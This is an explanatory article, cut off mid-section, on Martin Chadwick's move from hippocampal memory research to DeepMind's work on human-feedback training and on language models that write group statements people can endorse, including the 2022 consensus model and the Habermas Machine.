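# Martin Chadwick and language models that find agreement among people who disagree

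## From memory research to human feedback for language models, 2010 to 2022

Martin Chadwick is a neuroscientist who moved from research on human memory to artificial intelligence at DeepMind, the London laboratory now called Google DeepMind. He was a joint first author of the 2022 paper on a language model that writes statements for a divided group to endorse, and a co-author of the 2024 study of its successor, the Habermas Machine. Both papers bear on whose preferences an AI system should follow when people disagree about what it should say, a question that everyone who builds a chatbot has to answer somehow.

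The question comes from how developers train such systems. They pay people to rate a model's replies, then adjust the model to produce more of what the raters liked. This is harmless for a question about the radius of the Earth, because raters who can check the answer will mostly agree. But raters will disagree about taxes or immigration, and a method that combines all their ratings into one score in effect trains the model to please an invented typical user. Chadwick and his co-authors looked instead for text that people on opposite sides could accept. Almost all of this work is joint, so any account of his own part has to rely on author lists and contribution statements.

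### Memory in the scanner

Chadwick trained in Eleanor Maguire's laboratory at University College London (UCL). The entry *Martin J. Chadwick* in Neurotree, an online family tree of academics, lists him as a graduate student there from 2009 to 2012. Frith, in *Eleanor Maguire*, a memoir for the British Academy, describes her as a pioneer of brain imaging and virtual reality in the study of real-life memory; her most famous subjects were London taxi drivers. Much of her work and Chadwick's concerned the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that people need for remembering events. In November 2016 he gave a talk in Oxford on the neural basis of memory. The University of Oxford's listing for the talk, *Dr Martin Chadwick*, gives his affiliation as both UCL and DeepMind, so the memory researcher and the DeepMind author are the same person.

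His best-known early experiment tested whether a brain scan could reveal which of several events a person was remembering. In *Decoding Individual Episodic Memory Traces in the Human Hippocampus*, Chadwick, Hassabis and colleagues (2010) showed ten volunteers three seven-second film clips, fifteen times each. In each clip, a woman did something ordinary, such as finishing a coffee and binning the cup. The volunteers then lay in the scanner with their eyes closed and recalled the clips one at a time, 21 times on cue and 30 times by free choice. The scanner recorded blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity, in cubes of tissue 1.5 millimetres across. The team trained a classifier, a program that sorts patterns into categories, on the pattern across many cubes rather than on each cube alone, and tested it on recall trials kept out of the training.

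The classifier was right more often than the one time in three expected from guessing when it used activity in the hippocampus, and this held for every volunteer. It was less accurate, though still better than chance, with two neighbouring regions that feed the hippocampus. The test was narrow, since the program only had to choose among three heavily rehearsed clips, using earlier scans of people recalling those same clips. The result supports the idea that a single memory has its own pattern in the hippocampus, and that the pattern stays stable through dozens of recalls.

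Real memories overlap because people keep meeting the same colleagues in the same rooms. In *Decoding overlapping memories in the medial temporal lobes using high-resolution fMRI*, Chadwick, Hassabis and Maguire (2011) used green-screen filming to make four clips that shared much of their content. They found that the hippocampus held a distinct pattern for each clip, while neighbouring regions did not. But people also combine separate memories to work out things they have never witnessed, which raised the question of how the hippocampus helps to join memories if it keeps them apart.

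Koster, Chadwick and colleagues (2018), in *Big-Loop Recurrence within the Hippocampal System Supports Integration of Information across Episodes*, tested the theory that whatever the hippocampus retrieves returns to it as new input, so that recalling one memory can trigger recall of another. In the kind of task they used, a person learns that A goes with B and, separately, that B goes with C, and must then infer that A and C belong together. Hippocampal output passes through the deep layers of the entorhinal cortex and input through the superficial layers, which the team could tell apart using a very high-resolution scanner. They found retrieved information reappearing in the input layers, and the stronger the link between the deep and superficial layers, the better people did at the inference. The theory predicts this correlation, but the correlation cannot prove that the loop produces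 the inference.

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, was an author of all three memory papers.

### How human judgements train a language model

By 2022 Chadwick was working on language models. With ten co-authors, he wrote *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), which presented GopherCite, a DeepMind system that answers factual questions and backs each answer with a word-for-word quotation from a web page. GopherCite is a useful example here because the consensus systems use the same basic techniques.

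A language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Training on an enormous body of text makes it fluent, but is not designed to make its answers useful. For that, developers use fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the output they want. Menick and colleagues started from Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). They lacked a good set of examples, so they showed Gopher a few samples, generated tens of thousands of candidate answers, and paid contractors to pick out the good ones, which left about 5,000. After only sixty steps of training on these, the model quoted its sources perfectly about 75% of the time.

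Examples show a model what a good answer looks like. They do not show which of two passable answers is better, and for that developers build a reward model, a model trained on human judgements to predict how people will rate a text. GopherCite's raters saw a question with two answers, marked whether each was plausible and whether the quotation supported it, and chose the one they preferred. From 33,242 rated pairs the team trained a second, smaller network to give any answer a score, *r*. In the usual form of the calculation, the gap between two scores predicts the choice between them:

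P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

If the two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 50%. If A scores one point higher, it is about 73%. Training adjusts the network until these predictions fit the raters' actual choices as closely as possible. The network can then score answers that no person has seen, so it is a cheap substitute for the raters.

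Developers can use the scores in two ways. The simpler way is to generate several answers, score them all and show the user the best, which takes extra computing every time someone asks a question. The other is reinforcement learning, in which the language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This takes a lot of computing during training but no extra computing afterwards. The model can collapse into producing a single high-scoring answer, so the developers subtract a penalty from the score when its word choices drift too far from those of the model it started as.

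On a set of 115 short factual questions, raters found the fine-tuned model's first answer both plausible and supported 50.4% of the time. Reinforcement learning raised that to 60.9%. Picking the best of 64 answers from the fine-tuned model, without reinforcement learning, gave 80.0%, and combining the two methods gave 74.8%. The margins of error are six or seven points, so the difference between the last two figures may be noise, but Menick and colleagues suspected that reinforcement learning had made the answers less varied, leaving less to choose from. On questions that needed longer explanations, the combination did best, at 66.9%.

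A reward model can only reflect the criteria its raters used. When Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to make models repeat falsehoods, raters judged 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the system answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan, which supported the answer even though it was false.

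The choice of raters matters as much as the question they are asked. For GopherCite, Menick and colleagues compared contractors' preferences with their own and kept the contractors who agreed with them on 85% of a test set. All the reward model's training data came from this pool. This is ordinary quality control for factual questions, but on a question about immigration policy it would exclude the people whose disagreement one needs to hear. The team partly recognized this problem. They warned against presenting one view as true where society has reached no consensus, and noted that standard ways of cleaning up data can make matters worse by reducing many opinions to a majority vote.

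Chadwick encountered this problem at first hand. Menick and colleagues credit him and Vladimir Mikulik with leading the work on the quality of the human data. They also list him among those who designed the evaluations, built the web pages raters used, upheld ethical standards for participants and wrote the paper. They do not list him as working on the design of the training scheme, the reward model or the reinforcement learning. This is roughly the share of the work one would expect of an experimental psychologist. The experience may have led him to his later work on disagreement, but that is a guess.

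### Sparrow and its 23 rules

Six months after GopherCite, DeepMind extended the approach from single questions to conversation. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a chatbot built on Chinchilla, DeepMind's 2022 language model with 70 billion parameters. The paper's main idea was to ask raters about each of 23 short rules separately, rather than whether a reply was good or harmful in general. The rules included "Do not offer financial advice" and "Do not make statements which are threatening".

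Raters did two jobs. In the first, they read an unfinished conversation and picked the best of several replies. When a reply relied on a web search, the page showed the passage Sparrow had found, so raters could check the claim without doing their own research. Their choices provided data for a reward model of preference. In the second job, called adversarial probing, a participant received a single rule, tried to talk Sparrow into breaking it, and then reported whether it had. These conversations and reports provided data for a rule model, which estimates the probability that a conversation breaks a given rule.

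To answer a user, Sparrow generates eight candidate replies, four with search results and four without, and shows the one with the highest combined score:

score = e^p / (e^p + e^m) × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)^(1/n)

Here *p* is the reply's preference score, *m* the average preference score, and each *q* the estimated probability that the reply keeps one of the *n* rules. Breaking a single rule lowers the result only modestly. Suppose a reply is 99% likely to break one rule and certain to keep the other 22. The second factor then falls only from 1 to about 0.82, and if the reply's preference score is one point above average, it still ranks above an average reply that breaks no rules. Glaese and colleagues also used both models as rewards in reinforcement learning and found the same tension there, since training for preference alone made Sparrow more popular but also more likely to break rules.

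To test whether the separate rules helped, Glaese and colleagues collected 1,078 conversations, half aimed at a specific rule and half at a general ban on harmful statements. Two raters then independently judged each conversation against the rules. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, they reached 0.53 when the questions named specific harms and 0.37 when the question was simply whether the reply was harmful. Much of the apparent disagreement between raters therefore comes from vague questions, though not all of it, since 0.53 is still far from 1.

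Raters judged 78% of the finished Sparrow system's answers with evidence to be plausible and supported, compared with 61% for a version of Chinchilla that was given a written prompt and instructed to search every time, but not trained further. Participants who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. Training brought no improvement on stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, or medical and legal advice, partly because the team had collected less data on these subjects to protect the raters' well-being. Rules can also address only faults that are visible in a single conversation. On ambiguous questions about people from different social groups, bias towards stereotypes rose from 0.05 to 0.10 after reinforcement learning, on a scale where 0 is an even balance and 1 means always choosing the stereotype.

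Glaese and colleagues explicitly left open the question of who should write the rules. They had based their own on published research and advice from domain and legal experts, and they called for users and affected groups to take part in future. They also pointed out that the same method could enforce harmful rules as easily as good ones, so it matters who controls the rules and who can see them.

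The Sparrow paper's contribution statement lists Chadwick among the five people who designed and ran the collection of human data, the four responsible for its ethics, and those who wrote the paper. It credits six other people with curating the rules, and others with the reward models and the reinforcement learning. Sparrow is now dated, but the general approach of modelling human preferences spread. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), in *Deep mechanism design*, describe it as a standard feature of fine-tuning for large language models.

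### Votes in place of ratings

Another group at DeepMind had meanwhile used elections to address more directly the question of whose preferences to follow. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, published that July, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) had groups of four people play an investment game for money. In each round, every player received some coins and chose how many to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60% and then went back to the players under a redistribution rule. In most games, one player started each round with ten coins and the other three with fewer, so the players had reasons to want different rules.

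The team trained neural networks to imitate human players and their votes, then used reinforcement learning to find the redistribution rule that would win the most votes from these simulated players. New groups of people played one game under the resulting rule and one under a rival, and voted on which to play again. The learned rule took 66.2% of the votes against equal shares for all, 60.8% against a libertarian rule that paid each player in proportion to what they had put in, and 54.5% against a "liberal egalitarian" rule that paid according to the fraction of their own coins they had given. The learned rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one, except that it returned almost nothing to players who gave less than about half of what they had. When starting wealth was most unequal, it took 47.4% of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, which was not reliably different from an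 even split.

Chadwick is not among the study's eleven authors, but four of them, Jan Balaguer, Lucy Campbell-Gillingham, Matthew Botvinick and Christopher Summerfield, later wrote the 2022 consensus paper with him.

A vote counts people who disagree, whereas a pool of like-minded raters leaves them out, but the larger side still wins. When a rule passes with 54.5% support, nearly half the voters get a rule they did not choose. Koster and colleagues themselves raised the old worry about a tyranny of the majority, and suggested that designers might build in protections for minorities, as the law does. Tacchetti and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the game, later added that training on votes captures only a limited version of democracy because it leaves out deliberation. They hoped that language models might help people find agreement by talking.

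## The 2022 model that writes consensus statements

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) trained Chinchilla, the language model on which Sparrow was built, to turn a few people's written opinions on a political question into a short text that all of them might endorse. The paper's term for such a text is "consensus statement", but "group statement" is safer because the groups often fell short of consensus. Michiel Bakker, Chadwick and Hannah Sheahan are the first three of eleven authors and contributed equally. The paper does not break down their contributions further, so it is unclear which ideas or experiments were Chadwick's.

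### Why a typical user will not do

The paper starts from the problem with training a model for a typical user, and adds that such training also treats people's preferences as fixed. This does little harm when the task is summarising a news article, because the summary can be checked against the article, but there is no document that can settle a political question in that way. In a talk at MIT with the same title as the paper, Bakker (2023) gave the example of people planning a holiday together, when one wants a beach, another wants to hike and a third wants to get away from humans altogether. A model that has learned what the average holidaymaker likes will not help them much.

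An answer that no outside authority can certify needs some other justification. GopherCite's answers rested on a quoted source. Bakker and colleagues wanted their statements to rest on the opinions the group had written, and they did not train the model to hold a position or persuade anyone to adopt one. On this view, the people who wrote the opinions are the right judges of a statement. Earlier research on summarising opinions, mostly reviews of products, restaurants and films, had asked outsiders whether a summary looked reasonable, whereas Bakker and colleagues asked the group to judge each statement.

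### From opinions to a statement

The project needed questions on which people in Britain would disagree. The team wrote 152 by hand, then prompted Chinchilla with ten at a time to generate more, until they had 3,500. They read every question and removed any that were nonsensical, technical, or seemed likely to provoke extremist or discriminatory views. That left 2,922. A typical one is "Should we re-nationalise the railways?" The filter protected participants, but it probably also removed some of the bitterest disagreements in British politics. The team kept 602 questions out of training for later tests, including 302 from 14 topics that the training questions did not cover.

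Training and testing involved 3,211 people in the UK, who worked in 746 groups of four or five and earned about £15 an hour. Before seeing any of the model's text, they rated a position statement, which is the question turned into a claim ("We should lower the speed limit on roads"). They had five minutes to write their own opinion, with pasting disabled. Then they rated each group statement from 1 to 7 for agreement and for quality. They rated every statement twice, and the team dropped the ratings of people whose two answers often differed widely, about a third of the total.

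The system uses two fine-tuned copies of Chinchilla, the first of which writes draft statements. To train it, the team first gave the original model a question and the group's opinions, presented as the record of a citizens' jury (a panel of ordinary people who debate a public question), and had it continue the record with the jury's verdict. Participants rated the resulting statements for quality and agreement, and the team fine-tuned the model on those rated well for quality. They ignored the agreement ratings at this stage so that the drafts would keep taking different positions. After a second round with the improved model, they had 3,880 statements to train on.

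The second copy is a personalised reward model. Given the question, one person's opinion and a draft statement, it scores how much that person would agree with the draft. It learned from 10,434 pairs of statements in which a participant had clearly preferred one to the other, by much the same method as GopherCite's reward model. Unlike GopherCite's, its score depends on the reader as well as the text, so a draft that calls for a smoking ban can score high for one member of a group and low for another.

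After a group's members write their opinions, the first model produces 16 drafts, given the opinions in a new random order each time. The second model scores every draft for every member. A social welfare function, a formula from welfare economics, then combines each draft's individual scores into one group score, and the system selects the draft with the highest. Because this selection happens after the drafts are written, developers can change the formula without retraining the models.

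### Turning five scores into one

The formula has a single adjustable setting, α (alpha), which expresses how much the designer dislikes inequality:

W = [(u₁^(1−α) + u₂^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α)), for any α of 0 or more except 1

W = (u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ)^(1/n), for α = 1

Each *u* is one person's predicted agreement and *n* is the size of the group. At α = 0 the formula gives the ordinary average, which economists call utilitarian. At α = 1 it gives the geometric mean, or Nash welfare, which falls sharply if even one score is low. As α grows towards infinity, the result approaches the lowest score in the group. This case is named after John Rawls, the philosopher who argued for judging a society by how its worst-off members fare.

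Suppose the system has two drafts for a group of five people. The first delights four of them and offends the fifth, and the second gets a lukewarm rating of 5 from everyone.

| Welfare function | Scores 7, 7, 7, 6, 1 | Scores 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian (α = 0) | 5.6 | 5 | First draft |
| Nash (α = 1) | about 4.6 | 5 | Second draft |
| Rawlsian (α = ∞) | 1 | 5 | Second draft |

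The choice switches from the first draft to the second at an α of about 0.68, so in this case even a moderate dislike of inequality outweighs the satisfaction of four people.

All this assumes that one person's 5 means the same as another's, an assumption Bakker and colleagues adopted for simplicity. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) call this assumption questionable and say that relying on it may reward people who exaggerate how strongly they feel. Four of them had worked on the 2022 paper, but Chadwick did not co-write the later one.

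The reward model's training gives another reason for doubt. It compares two statements rated by the same person, so only the gap between that person's scores matters. Adding ten points to all of one member's scores would not change how well the model predicts that member's choices. It also would not change how drafts rank by average score, because every draft gains the same amount, but it could change how they rank by minimum score, because the extra points can change who counts as the worst off. The successor system uses rankings to avoid comparing how strongly different people feel.

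### What participants preferred

In the main experiment, 530 people in groups of five rated statements from four versions of the system without knowing which version wrote each one. The full version used the utilitarian average. Excluding ties, its statements got higher average agreement from the group in more than 70% of comparisons with Chinchilla without fine-tuning, whether that model was given instructions alone or instructions with examples. The full version also beat a fine-tuned model that wrote a single draft with no selection, but by less. Most of the improvement on familiar topics therefore came from fine-tuning on well-rated statements, and a smaller part came from predicting what each person would accept.

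The team also trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters, a fiftieth of the full model's size, on the same data. According to the paper's appendix, this small model beat the large model without this training in about 75% of comparisons, and lost to the large trained model in 59%. The small model did have the advantage of learning from text that the large one had written.

In about half of all rounds, which the team called divisive, at least one member of the group stood on the other side of the position statement from the rest. The most quoted result is that the full system produced a statement with which everyone at least somewhat agreed in 40.8% of these rounds. The untrained model, with no examples or fine-tuning, did so in 33.8%. The margins of error are about five points each way, so training added perhaps seven points, and the true gain may be smaller or larger. Much of the agreement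 probably comes from the format, because people have to take sides on a bare claim such as "We should ban smoking in the home", while a paragraph has room for concessions to each side.

Bakker and colleagues also compared the model's statements with human opinions. Each of 189 participants, in groups of four, rated three model statements and the anonymous opinions of the other three members. Participants rated their favourite model statement above their favourite human opinion 65% of the time. The figure was 59.5% with new participants and topics absent from the training. They report no apparent loss of performance on new topics, but the margins of error for these two figures barely overlap, so some loss seems likely.

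The comparison was also uneven. The participants wrote their own opinions, often well, but nobody had asked them to seek consensus. The model had everyone's opinions to work from, including the rater's. The result therefore shows that people tend to prefer a text that takes account of their own view to one that gives somebody else's, but not that a model writes better compromises than a person who sets out to write one.

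To test whether the statements reflected a group's own opinions or were just agreeable text about British politics, the team secretly left out one or two of the five opinions when generating some of them. People whose opinions were left out agreed with the statement less, by 0.47 points on the seven-point scale. They rated its quality only 0.10 points lower, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. This is the best evidence in the paper that the statements reflect the particular group, since a generally pleasant text would have pleased both sets of people equally. But half a point is a modest effect, and the model's general fluency may explain a good part of why people agreed.

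In one example from the appendix, three people opposed a government ban on smoking in the home and one supported it. The winning draft opposed smoking in public places but said that the home is private and people should decide for themselves. Two of the opponents strongly agreed with the draft, the third somewhat agreed, and the supporter of a ban somewhat disagreed. The draft put the majority's position tactfully, and the group as a whole liked it more than the statements from the other three versions of the system.

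In the second, odder example, five people wrote about whether the government should subsidise house prices, and one of them was flatly against it. The winning statement opens with "We believe" and then copies one participant's opinion almost word for word, including the line "I wouldn't want this to be seen as a handout to the idle." It leaves out the opponent's argument. The system picks whichever text scores highest, whether or not it combines the group's views, so a single member's opinion can sometimes win.

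### Welfare functions that made no difference

The choice of welfare function is the part of the design that most directly concerns minorities, because a designer who worries about them can raise α. Bakker and colleagues tested whether this worked in a separate experiment. They had the system choose statements by the utilitarian, Nash and Rawlsian rules, then computed all three kinds of welfare from the ratings people actually gave. Each rule should have scored highest on its own kind of welfare, but none did. In the only statistically significant comparison, the least satisfied person was better off with statements chosen by the utilitarian rule, which aims for the highest average, than with those chosen by the Rawlsian rule, which aims to help that person most.

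The team thinks the stricter rules added little because the utilitarian version already helped dissenters. In the main experiment, it raised the lowest rating in the group as well as the average. The smoking example fits this account. The supporter of a ban gave the winning draft a 3, and none of the other three statements had a lowest rating above 3, so a stricter rule would hardly have helped the least satisfied member.

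But if the result in the wrong direction is not a fluke, it needs a further explanation. Averaging smooths out errors in the reward model, because a score that is too high for one person may offset one that is too low for another. The Rawlsian rule uses only the lowest score, which is often the one the model has most underestimated. Finding the lowest score also requires comparing levels between people, which the model was not trained to do. Either problem could make the Rawlsian rule worse than the plain average at satisfying the least satisfied person.

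The claim that the system serves minorities is therefore only partly supported. Dissenters did prefer the full system's statements to those of its simpler rivals, but there is no evidence that the adjustable setting protected them, so a designer could not have relied on a high α to do so. Later researchers have looked for ways to make the setting effective. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) describes methods that take the least satisfied person into account as the text is generated, instead of choosing among finished drafts. These methods estimate that person's satisfaction from a language model's probabilities, so people would still have to confirm that they notice any difference.

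### What the team warned about

Bakker and colleagues warn that a model which learns what people will agree to could also learn to manipulate them in politics, the media or advertising. They also warn that nothing in the training rewards factual accuracy, so a group could endorse a false statement. This second risk arises because a statement's authority rests on the group's opinions, which do not determine factual matters such as whether lower speed limits save lives.

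They also worried that an official could present a statement as unanimous when a minority had rejected it, or use it to justify a decision the group never discussed. Participants may also have rated a statement as good simply because they agreed with it, or agreed with it because it sounded authoritative. If so, the opinions of confident writers could gain more influence than the rest and widen existing differences in power.

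All the participants lived in the UK and came from an online recruitment platform. The team suspected that they were more alike than the country's population, which would make agreement easier to reach. The groups were small, partly because Chinchilla could take in only a handful of opinions at once. The team did not release its code or data, so outsiders could judge the system only by the published numbers and examples. The team also wrote little in the paper about whether consensus is the right goal, which was the main objection from later critics.

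### Chadwick on whose values AI should follow

Chadwick's views on these questions are recorded only in joint papers, mainly this one. The paper describes consensus as necessary for cooperation and fundamental to democracy, and presents the language model as a drafting aid for groups that want to reach consensus. Researchers now call the wider aim pluralistic alignment, which *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) defines as alignment that explicitly accounts for people's varying opinions and values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) cites the 2022 paper. In one version of pluralistic alignment, a model's answers would vary in the same proportions as opinions in the population. Bakker and colleagues instead sought a single text for a particular group.

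The other paper that bears on his views is about who should choose the principles behind an AI system, a choice in which Sparrow's authors had asked for wider participation. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, argue that developers should not simply build in their own values, and that a society with many moral outlooks needs a fair way to choose. Chadwick is the sixth of the paper's eight authors. They tested a process based on Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose if they did not know what position they would occupy in society.

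Participants played a tree-harvesting game with an AI assistant and three bots, which most participants believed were human. Some players' fields held many more trees than others. Each participant chose whether the assistant should gather as many trees as possible, which favoured players with rich fields, or help those who were worst off. In the second of five studies, with 890 recruits, the odds of choosing to help the worst off were 2.6 times as high among people who did not yet know which field they would get as among those who did. The team later asked people who had chosen to help the worst off, and had benefited from it, what they would choose if they had a rich field. Of those who had first chosen without knowing their field, 66% made the same choice again, compared with 30% of those who had known.

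The effect depended on wording. Not knowing one's position made no reliable difference when the team replaced the descriptions of the two principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" and left only bar charts to explain them. Still, in four of the five studies, people who chose impartially leaned towards helping whoever had least. The Rawlsian welfare function is based on the same principle, but it had failed to help the least satisfied person when the consensus model used it.

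## The Habermas Machine experiments, 2023 to 2024

The next system chooses among drafts by a ranked vote instead of using welfare functions. It then lets the group criticise the winning draft and writes a second version. Its developers named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the German theorist who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *Science*, October 2024) describes the system and seven experiments on it, which involved 5,734 adults in the UK in total. The team registered its main analyses in advance and, unlike the 2022 team, released its questions and human data.

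Chadwick is the fifth of the paper's twelve authors. The contribution statement credits him with conceptualization, methodology and project administration, each shared with at least four others. It does not list him under investigation, supervision, or drafting or reviewing the text. These credits are too general to trace a particular experiment or feature of the machine to him.

### Private opinions and private critiques

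The machine is a caucus mediator, one that takes each party's views in private and then proposes a text meant to be acceptable to all. Participants never spoke to one another, which spared them the pressure to please the group and stopped forceful speakers from dominating, but also removed the chance to build trust.

In a typical session, a group of five discussed three questions in about an hour. Participants had five minutes to write an opinion on each question, and these opinions averaged 65 words. The machine then generated several group statements (four, according to *Habermas Machine*, an online digest of the paper and its supplement). The participants rated and ranked these, and each wrote a critique of the winner. The machine used the critiques, the original opinions and the first winner to write revised statements, which the group ranked again. Participants then chose between the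 first winner and the revised one. They knew throughout that an algorithm had written the statements.

The machine keeps the two-part design of 2022, in which it generates 16 drafts and scores them with a personalised reward model. The reward model is now much smaller, at 1.4 billion parameters, and the machine uses its scores only to predict how each person would rank the drafts. It then picks one draft by running a simulated election with these predicted rankings. The machine repeats the whole procedure for each statement it shows the participants, who then vote on the statements under the same election rule.

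### Why near-identical drafts do not split the vote

When one model writes sixteen drafts from the same five opinions, the drafts will often be alike, and similar candidates can take votes from each other. Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2022), in *Obvious Independence of Clones*, give the example of the 1934 election for governor of Oregon. Peter Zimmerman lost the Republican primary to Joe Dunne but ran anyway as an independent. The Democrat won with 116,677 votes, against 95,519 for Zimmerman and 86,923 for Dunne, although Zimmerman and Dunne together took about 60% of the vote.

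The same thing could happen to a group of five choosing among three similar drafts, A1, A2 and A3, and a different one, B:

| Person | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 | A2 | A3 | B |
| 2 | A2 | A1 | A3 | B |
| 3 | A3 | A1 | A2 | B |
| 4 | B | A1 | A2 | A3 |
| 5 | B | A1 | A2 | A3 |

If only first choices count, B wins with two votes, although three of the five people like it least. The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses, compares the drafts in pairs. A1 beats B by 3 to 2, and beats both A2 and A3 by 4 to 1. It wins every comparison, so the method selects it. Without A2 and A3, A1 would still beat B by 3 to 2, so the extra copies don't change the result.

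Sometimes no draft beats all the others. Nine voters might prefer X to Y by 7 to 2, Y to Z by 6 to 3, and Z to X by 5 to 4. The Schulze method then compares chains of victories, where a chain's strength is the smallest number of winning votes in any of its victories. The chain from X through Y to Z has a strength of 6, while Z's direct win over X has a strength of 5, so X ranks above Z. X also ranks above Y, by 7 to 5, so X wins. In *The Schulze Method of Voting*, Schulze (2018) proves that any candidate who beats every rival head to head wins, and that adding clones cannot change whether an outside candidate wins. The Debian software project has used the method since 2003, and the Wikimedia Foundation has elected board members with it.

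The guarantee applies only to clones. Berker and colleagues explain that candidates are clones only if no voter ranks another candidate between them. Two drafts that differ by a sentence are therefore not clones if the reward model predicts that one person would rank a third draft between them. The election also cannot pick a good compromise that the first model never wrote, and the team did nothing to make the drafts varied beyond preventing exact duplicates, as Tessler and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 essay.

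Rankings also don't record how strongly people feel. In the earlier example, one draft scores 7, 7, 7, 6 and 1, and the other gets a 5 from everybody. The first draft would win the vote by 4 to 1, although the fifth person hates it. The voting rule gives a lone dissenter no special protection, so any protection has to come from the content of the drafts and from the critiques.

### The contest with human mediators

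To find out whether people could do the same job, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and chose one member of each at random to be the mediator. The researchers told the mediators how to write a good group statement and paid them a bonus whenever the group preferred theirs. These bonuses could increase their pay by about half. In each round, the other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine. They preferred the machine's 56% of the time. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly and rated them higher for quality.

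The machine's statements were longer than the mediators', at about 126 words to 105, and participants tended to favour longer statements. Participants still endorsed the machine's statements more after a statistical adjustment for length. The machine was also faster, taking seconds rather than the several minutes the mediators needed.

This is a better test than the one in 2022, which compared the model's statements with opinions that weren't written as compromises. But the human mediators were amateurs from the same pool as the other participants, and a professional might have done better. The test also compared only first drafts, with no critique round. A human mediator who could revise after reading the group's objections might have improved as much as the machine did.

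Another 155 people, who had not taken part in the discussions, rated the statements. They found the machine's clearer and more informative, less illogical, better at capturing the majority view, and less likely to represent the writer's own opinion. They saw no reliable difference in whether a statement summarised the opinions fairly, included the minority view or was polarising.

The machine and the amateurs scored equally on the direct question about fairness, but the one-page summary printed with the paper lists "perceived fairness" among the qualities that outsiders rated higher for the machine. The closest support for this is the finding about the writer's own opinion. A mediator who keeps personal views out of the text is impartial in one sense, but can still leave out somebody else's views.

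### What the critiques added

The main experiments involved 1,692 people in 349 groups, who completed 1,047 rounds of discussion. The team divided them into three cohorts, partly to compare versions of the machine with different components removed and partly to test it on topics outside its training. Participants in the three cohorts preferred the revised statement to the first one at rates of 68%, 64% and 66%.

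Participants might have preferred the revised statement merely because it came later and they had worked for it, an effect of effort that psychologists call effort justification. The team therefore ran a control experiment with 245 new participants in 50 groups. Everyone wrote critiques and then ranked a set of machine-written statements, only some of which were generated using those critiques. Participants ranked these statements higher than the others, even after an adjustment for length. Since everyone had made the same effort, this is good evidence that the content of the critiques improved the text.

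When the team compared the system's components, the simulated election contributed most to the group's endorsement, according to Tessler and colleagues in the 2026 essay. In the 2022 study, most of the gain had come from fine-tuning the model that writes the drafts. The small reward model also predicted people's rankings better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a far larger Google model that the team prompted but did not fine-tune. As *Habermas Machine* describes the test, Gemini only predicted rankings and did not write statements for groups to judge. Gemini 1.5 Pro is also long out of date, so the result doesn't show whether a current model would still need this special training.

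In one session described in the paper's supplement, five people discussed whether voting should be compulsory. The winning first statement said that compulsory voting might have benefits but mainly opposed it. It also proposed that the government invest in other ways of raising turnout, which no participant had mentioned. The revised statements changed only small details. By then one participant had stopped responding, and that person still disagreed with the other four at the end. A suggestion nobody made can be a useful compromise, but it also means that the statement may go beyond what the participants contributed.

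### Whether people changed their minds

People can all endorse a statement without changing their views on the underlying question. To measure whether views changed, the team had participants rate a position statement, such as "Taxes are too high", before the first discussion and after the last. They then calculated group agreement as the difference between the percentages of participants on each side. A group that splits 4 to 1 scores 60, and a unanimous group scores 100.

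Group agreement rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points in the three cohorts, or about eight on average. In the first cohort, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. One person in a group of five switching from the minority to the majority raises the score by 40 points, so an average rise of eight is equivalent to one such switch in every five discussions. The switch may be small, from "somewhat disagree" to "somewhat agree". Participants gave their second rating at the end of the same session, so it does not measure whether the change lasted.

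Participants' own accounts suggest something similar. In 30.1% of cases they said their view had moved closer to the group's, and in 60.3% they said it had not changed. Yet in two thirds of cases they chose the final group statement over their original opinion as the better expression of their current view. Many people apparently thought the statement expressed their existing view better than they had, or was at least compatible with it.

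The team tested whether reading other people's arguments was enough to produce the shift. In this test, 372 people in 75 groups rated each other's opinions but never saw a group statement. Agreement within these groups fell by an estimated half a point, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the difference from the main cohorts was statistically significant. The comparison is slightly imperfect because these participants also wrote no critiques, and so had less reason to think the question over.

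The groups with human mediators wrote no critiques either, and in the rounds that the human mediator won, their opinions converged by a similar amount. The team had not planned this analysis in advance, and it covers only the rounds in which people had written the better text, but it suggests that opinions converge because people read a good group statement, whoever wrote it. Tessler and colleagues accept that caucus mediation itself may be responsible, rather than anything peculiar to the AI. If so, the reasons to use the machine instead of a person are mostly speed and cost.

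### Minority voices and majority drift

About 77% of the rounds in the main cohorts began with a disagreement, so the team could study how the machine treated minority opinions. They used a sentence encoder, a program that turns texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each question they encoded a plain yes and a plain no, drew a line between the two, and measured where every opinion and group statement fell along it. They then calculated which mixture of majority and minority opinions best reproduced the group statement's position.

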